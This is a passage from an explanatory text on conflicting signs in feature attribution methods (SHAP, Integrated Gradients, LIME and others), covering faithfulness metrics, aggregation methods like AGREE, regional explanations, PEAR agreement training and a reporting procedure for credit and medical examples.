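The two survey participants who wanted to measure faithfulness had a reasonable idea: change the input, see what the model does, and prefer the explanation that predicted it better. One such test, called infidelity, treats an attribution as a rate of change. For each change $I$ to the instance, it compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the real one:

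$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In the fertiliser example, the gradient is −2 per bag. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives +3 for three bags, or +1 per bag. The table scores how well each predicts the model's output for two kinds of change, and a lower score is better.

| Change to the field | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of Integrated Gradients |
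|---|---|---|
| Half a bag more or half a bag less, equally often | 0.06 | 2.31 |
| Removing all three bags | 81 | 0 |

The test can't settle the conflict because its result depends on how much the tester changes the feature. The gradient scores better for small changes, and Integrated Gradients scores better when the feature is removed completely.

Other tests use an explanation only to select the most important features. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the analyst removes those features, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when the analyst keeps only those features, and a small fall is good. If the analyst selects features by absolute value, reversing a sign changes neither measure, so these tests can't show which of two opposite signs is right.

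Criteria for evaluating an explanation's faithfulness can also disagree with each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a loan applicant who has a short credit history, high use of available credit, missed payments and recent credit inquiries. The first two add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features. The lender has to name two reasons for the denial. In this example, removing a feature means replacing its value with that of an approved applicant.

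| Reasons named | Sum of their Shapley values | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments and high credit use | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |

The first row scores better on sufficiency, and the second scores better on comprehensiveness. The two metrics disagree because removing high credit use eliminates the whole joint effect of 4, while keeping it without the short credit history preserves none of that effect.

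Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one test often ranked last on another. Some tests also depended strongly on settings that their inventors hadn't documented.

Shanklin and colleagues explain why this happens by rewriting eight tests in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the instance, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The tests differ in these parts, so they measure different things, and better measurement wouldn't make them agree.

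They argue that this happens because an attribution can be read as several different claims. "Missed payments: 3" could mean that the score depends on missed payments, that missed payments are enough to produce a high score, or that removing them would lower the score by 3. Each test checks one of these claims, so an analyst should choose the test that fits how people will use the explanation, and justify that choice.

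US law requires lenders to tell people the principal reasons for a credit denial. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Their example uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold, because the denial notice should show where the application fell short. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Someone who uses 40% of their available credit looks worse than a baseline of 20% but better than one of 50%.

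They find no such clear answer for joint effects. Dividing the 4 points equally avoids counting them twice, but it leaves credit use out of the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log-odds more than correcting either of the reasons named. Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone can also leave out features that matter. If either of two features is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so neither would appear in the notice.

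Sarpong and Commey recommend running several different tests and reporting where they disagree. That is useful if the report also states what each test checks. Otherwise, readers who couldn't choose between conflicting explanations will have the same problem with the test scores.

A simpler check can rule out a bad method. The analyst replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and computes the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they can't show much about what the model learned. Two methods can both pass this check and still give opposite signs.

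### Combining the explanations

Averaging two explanations seems like a fair compromise, but it is a poor way to handle a sign conflict. Here are explanations A and B from the earlier detection example, with their average:

| Feature | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.42 | −0.38 | +0.02 |
| 2 | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| 3 | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.075 |
| 4 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.005 |

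Both methods rank feature 1 first, but it comes fourth in the average. A reader who sees only the last column would conclude that feature 1 hardly matters. Normalising the explanations first doesn't help, since the average of +0.46 and −0.44 is still only 0.01. The average also has no clear meaning if one number is a slope and the other is a contribution.

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more careful way to combine explanations. The method converts each explanation's scores to ranks, so that differences in units don't matter. It then averages the ranks, giving more weight to explanations that agree with the others. It can measure agreement by counting shared top features or by checking whether cases with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another.

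AGREE produces a ranking, so its result has no signs. If it ranks features by absolute value, feature 1 comes first in both A and B and stays first in the combined ranking, which doesn't show that the methods disagree about its direction. If it ranks them from most positive to most negative, feature 1 is first in A and last in B, so its average rank is 3, in the middle of the five features.

Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on neural networks trained on eight datasets. They used its combined importance scores as feature weights in a separate predictor, which bases each prediction on the five most similar cases. For explanations of single predictions, AGREE did at least as well as a simple average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets. For explanations of whole models, it brought no real improvement.

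This shows that the combined scores can help another predictor, but they may not describe the original model, because a feature could be useful for predicting the outcome even if the original model ignored it. The test also can't show whether the scores have the right sign, because the second predictor uses only the size of each weight.

Giving more weight to methods that agree can also favour methods that are nearly copies of each other. On COMPAS, the gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly because both measure local slopes. If someone combined them with SHAP, the two slope methods would outweigh it even when the reader wanted to know about contributions.

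A simpler rule, which Laberge and colleagues attribute to Roy and colleagues, is to report only the features that both methods rank in their top $k$ and give the same sign. With $k = 3$, only feature 2 would remain from A and B. This avoids false claims about direction, but an applicant whose bankruptcy disappears from the list may think it played no part. Pirie and colleagues describe the same work as showing features in green if the signs match and in red if they don't. Colouring the features is better than leaving them out because it lets the reader see the conflict.

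### Explaining different regions separately

If a feature raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others, a separate explanation for each group can remove the conflict. In the earlier irrigation model, $f(a, b) = 3ab - a$, let the temperature $b$ be either 1 (hot) or −1 (cold), equally often. Among hot fields the model simplifies to $2a$, and among cold fields to $-4a$. For a hot field with $a = 1$, restricting the background data to hot fields makes three methods agree:

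| Method | Irrigation, compared with all fields | Irrigation, compared with hot fields |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −1 | +2 |
| SHAP | +0.5 | +2 |
| Local permutation importance | +2 | +2 |

Laberge and colleagues find such regions automatically with a decision tree. Their algorithm tries splitting the data on different features and values. It keeps the split that leaves the model closest to additive within the two parts, or the one that most reduces the difference between partial dependence and permutation importance. It then repeats the process inside each part.

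Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 of these trees to 60 random forests and boosted-tree models trained on six datasets. Smaller regions usually have smaller attributions, so even random splits reduce the differences between methods. The researchers therefore compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's predictions. Their trees reduced disagreement more than either, even though the ordinary decision trees shrank the attributions more.

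Some of the regions were also easy to interpret. For random forests that predicted income from US census data, every tree first separated married from unmarried people. Among older people, age then had a negative attribution if they were married and a positive one if they weren't. In a model of hourly bike rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. All the trees for this dataset split on working days first. The model predicts peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

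The GRANITE framework by Herbinger and colleagues, whose theorems appeared earlier, extends the approach to conflicts that come from correlated features. The analyst chooses two explanations, and the algorithm looks for splits that reduce the difference between them. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would have too few cases, and it undoes splits that bring too little improvement. For a boosted-tree model of bike rentals, the following share of the original disagreement remained:

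| Source of disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the method counts interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Whether the method takes correlations into account | 36% | 16% | 11% |

Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar, but all these figures come from one dataset. They measure how much the explanations differ, so they don't show how many signs still conflict. Some of the improvement may also come from smaller attributions, as Laberge and colleagues warn.

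Splitting the data into regions makes the explanation longer. With eight regions, the reader has to find the right one and then read an explanation that applies only there. Herbinger and colleagues note that smooth effects may need many regions. Suppose temperatures in the irrigation model are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a field has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. After a split at 0, partial dependence gives irrigation +0.5 and local permutation importance gives it −0.4. The signs match only after another split at 0.5, when partial dependence gives −0.25 and local permutation importance still gives −0.4.

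Each split also changes which data a case is compared with, and therefore what its attributions mean. The hot field in the table has a SHAP value of 1.5 for temperature when compared with all fields, but zero when compared only with hot fields, because they are all equally hot. Someone who wants to know whether the heat mattered needs the comparison with all fields. Attributions can also jump at the boundary between regions, even if the model's output changes smoothly.

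Splitting the data into regions can't remove every kind of conflict. Laberge and colleagues' method covers partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance, but not LIME or gradients. In a linear credit model, a feature's slope and its SHAP value have opposite signs for anyone whose value for that feature is below average. Within a smaller region, the same is true for anyone below that region's average.

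### Training a model so that its explanations agree

All the options so far leave the model alone. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. Their method, PEAR, trains a neural network to predict accurately and to get similar explanations from two attribution methods, $E_1$ and $E_2$. Training minimises

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big]$$

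Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, and $p$ is the Pearson correlation between the attributions themselves. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement matters compared with accuracy, and $\mu$ how much the ranks matter compared with the raw numbers. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but minimising that formula would reward disagreement.)

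The Spearman term ranks features by absolute value, so it ignores signs. If two explanations are identical and every sign in one of them is then flipped, the Spearman correlation stays at 1 and the Pearson correlation drops from 1 to −1. Schwarzschild and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.75 in most of their experiments. With that setting, the expression in square brackets, which rewards agreement, falls only from its maximum of 1 to 0.5.

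The researchers trained networks on three tabular datasets to make the gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods that weren't used in the training, rising from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Sign agreement and the other five measures by Krishna and colleagues also improved.

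On a dataset about electricity prices, the improvement came with a drop in accuracy of less than two percentage points. On all three datasets, the networks stayed more accurate than a logistic regression. That comparison matters because anyone who would accept a logistic regression's accuracy could use one and read its coefficients.

Methods could also agree because their explanations have become meaningless. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME put random features among its top five 11.8% of the time for an ordinary network and 9.1% for one trained with PEAR. On the bank marketing data, PEAR training reduced the share of SmoothGrad explanations with a random feature in the top five from 43.1% to less than 1%. The explanations still distinguished useful features from useless ones, but this test doesn't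 check whether the signs are correct.

Training for agreement made the networks closer to linear. Penalising large weights did too, but it hardly improved agreement. Linearity alone does not prevent sign conflicts, as the linear credit model shows.

Agreement between methods does not make a conclusion correct. For the patient in the earlier treatment example, the gradient and marginal SHAP both give treatment a value of −1, but the same model also fits data from a hospital where more treatment harms patients.

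Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement doesn't automatically make a model more interpretable, and they didn't test whether PEAR helps people make better decisions. PEAR also doesn't help explain decisions that a model has already made. If a lender retrains its model after a customer complains, the new explanations describe the new model, but the customer wants to know why the old one denied the loan.

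### Should conflicts be removed or investigated?

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that developers should be able to reduce disagreement. The visual tool *XALIGN* is based on the opposite view, that a conflict is useful because it shows where an explanation needs checking. It displays TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME side by side, along with rules from the same random forest. Experts look for contradictions and compare them with their knowledge of the subject.

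In one case study, the tool showed explanations of credit risk for German loan applicants. All three attribution methods agreed that savings below 100 marks pointed towards bad credit, and the rules supported this. For the feature "other instalment plans", the three methods also agreed, but the rules pointed towards the opposite outcome. The paper recommends caution with that feature.

However, that contradiction may reveal little about the model. XALIGN counts how many rules mention a feature, and a rule that applies to very few people counts as much as one that applies to many. Most of the differences between the attribution methods were in the strength of the attributions. The tool also averages attributions over groups of similar values, so two methods can match in the display and still conflict for one applicant.

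All three experts who tried XALIGN said it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction. The other two were unsure. The case studies stop before the last step, in which users would improve the data, the rules or the choice of method. We don't yet know whether investigating conflicts this way leads to better models or decisions.

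Each view is right about some conflicts. If one program explains approval and the other explains denial, or if LIME's sign changes from run to run, the conflict comes from the analysis and the analyst should remove it. If irrigation helps hot fields and harms cold ones, the opposite signs are evidence of how the model works, and removing the conflict before looking for its cause would lose that evidence. The regional methods use it to decide where to split the data, which reduces the conflict.

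The XALIGN paper also warns that agreement between explanations doesn't make a model correct, fair or causally valid. People who investigate only conflicts can therefore miss faults that don't cause the methods to disagree. For example, if a model wrongly treats a fever as a good sign, every method may explain it the same way.

### A procedure for one flagged feature

The steps below assume that someone has flagged a feature and can run the model.

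1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and that both attributions are above their noise floors. If they aren't, fix the comparison or report that the sign is unreliable.
2. Write down the reader's question, including what the reader wants to compare the case with. Do this before choosing a method, so that the more convenient sign doesn't influence the question.
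3. Change one setting at a time and record the sign after each change. Note which change makes the signs match, if any does.
4. Answer the question with the method that fits it. For a question about direction, vary the feature over realistic values and look at the model's predictions.
5. Repeat the check with other realistic values of the remaining features. If the direction changes, report the condition, such as "on hot fields", with each sign.
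6. Decide which claims the results don't support, and name them in the report. Any claim about what would happen to a patient, an applicant or a crop in reality belongs here unless other evidence supports it.

If the signs still differ after these steps and neither method suits the question better, the report should show both attributions without averaging them and make no claim about direction.

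In the treatment example, the model is $f(t, s) = -t + 4s$, where $t$ is treatment intensity and $s$ is disease severity. For the patient with $t = s = 1$, marginal SHAP gives treatment −1 and conditional SHAP gives it +1.25. Both calculations are exact and use the same output, features and data. Switching the conditional method to marginal filling changes the value from +1.25 to −1, so the correlation between treatment and severity explains the conflict. If the reader asks whether the model would predict a lower risk with more intensive treatment and the same severity, the answer is yes, because $t$ has a negative coefficient.

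The analyst then queries the model to answer the reader's question about it. Treatment intensities between 0.5 and 1.5 are common in the data for patients this ill. Raising treatment from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the predicted risk from 3.5 to 2.5. Because the model is linear, the effect is the same at every level of severity.

### A model report

Sarpong and Commey show how short a good record of the settings can be. Their sample entry for a credit model names the output, the 14 features, the 1,000 reference cases and the exact algorithm. It also warns that income and the ratio of debt to income have a correlation of 0.71. For a sign conflict, the report should add the reader's question, both signs and the claim it withholds. A report on the patient could read:

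> The model would predict a lower risk for this patient if treatment were more intensive and disease severity stayed the same. Raising treatment intensity from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the predicted risk from 3.5 to 2.5. The patient's current predicted risk is 3, compared with an average of 0. Marginal SHAP gives treatment −1 and conditional SHAP gives it +1.25, although both use the same model, features and patient data, and neither contains sampling error. The signs differ because sicker patients usually get more intensive treatment (correlation 0.9), which conditional SHAP takes into account and marginal SHAP does not. These results do not show whether more treatment would help or harm this patient. Answering that would take a clinical trial, or data on the other reasons why doctors chose each patient's treatment.
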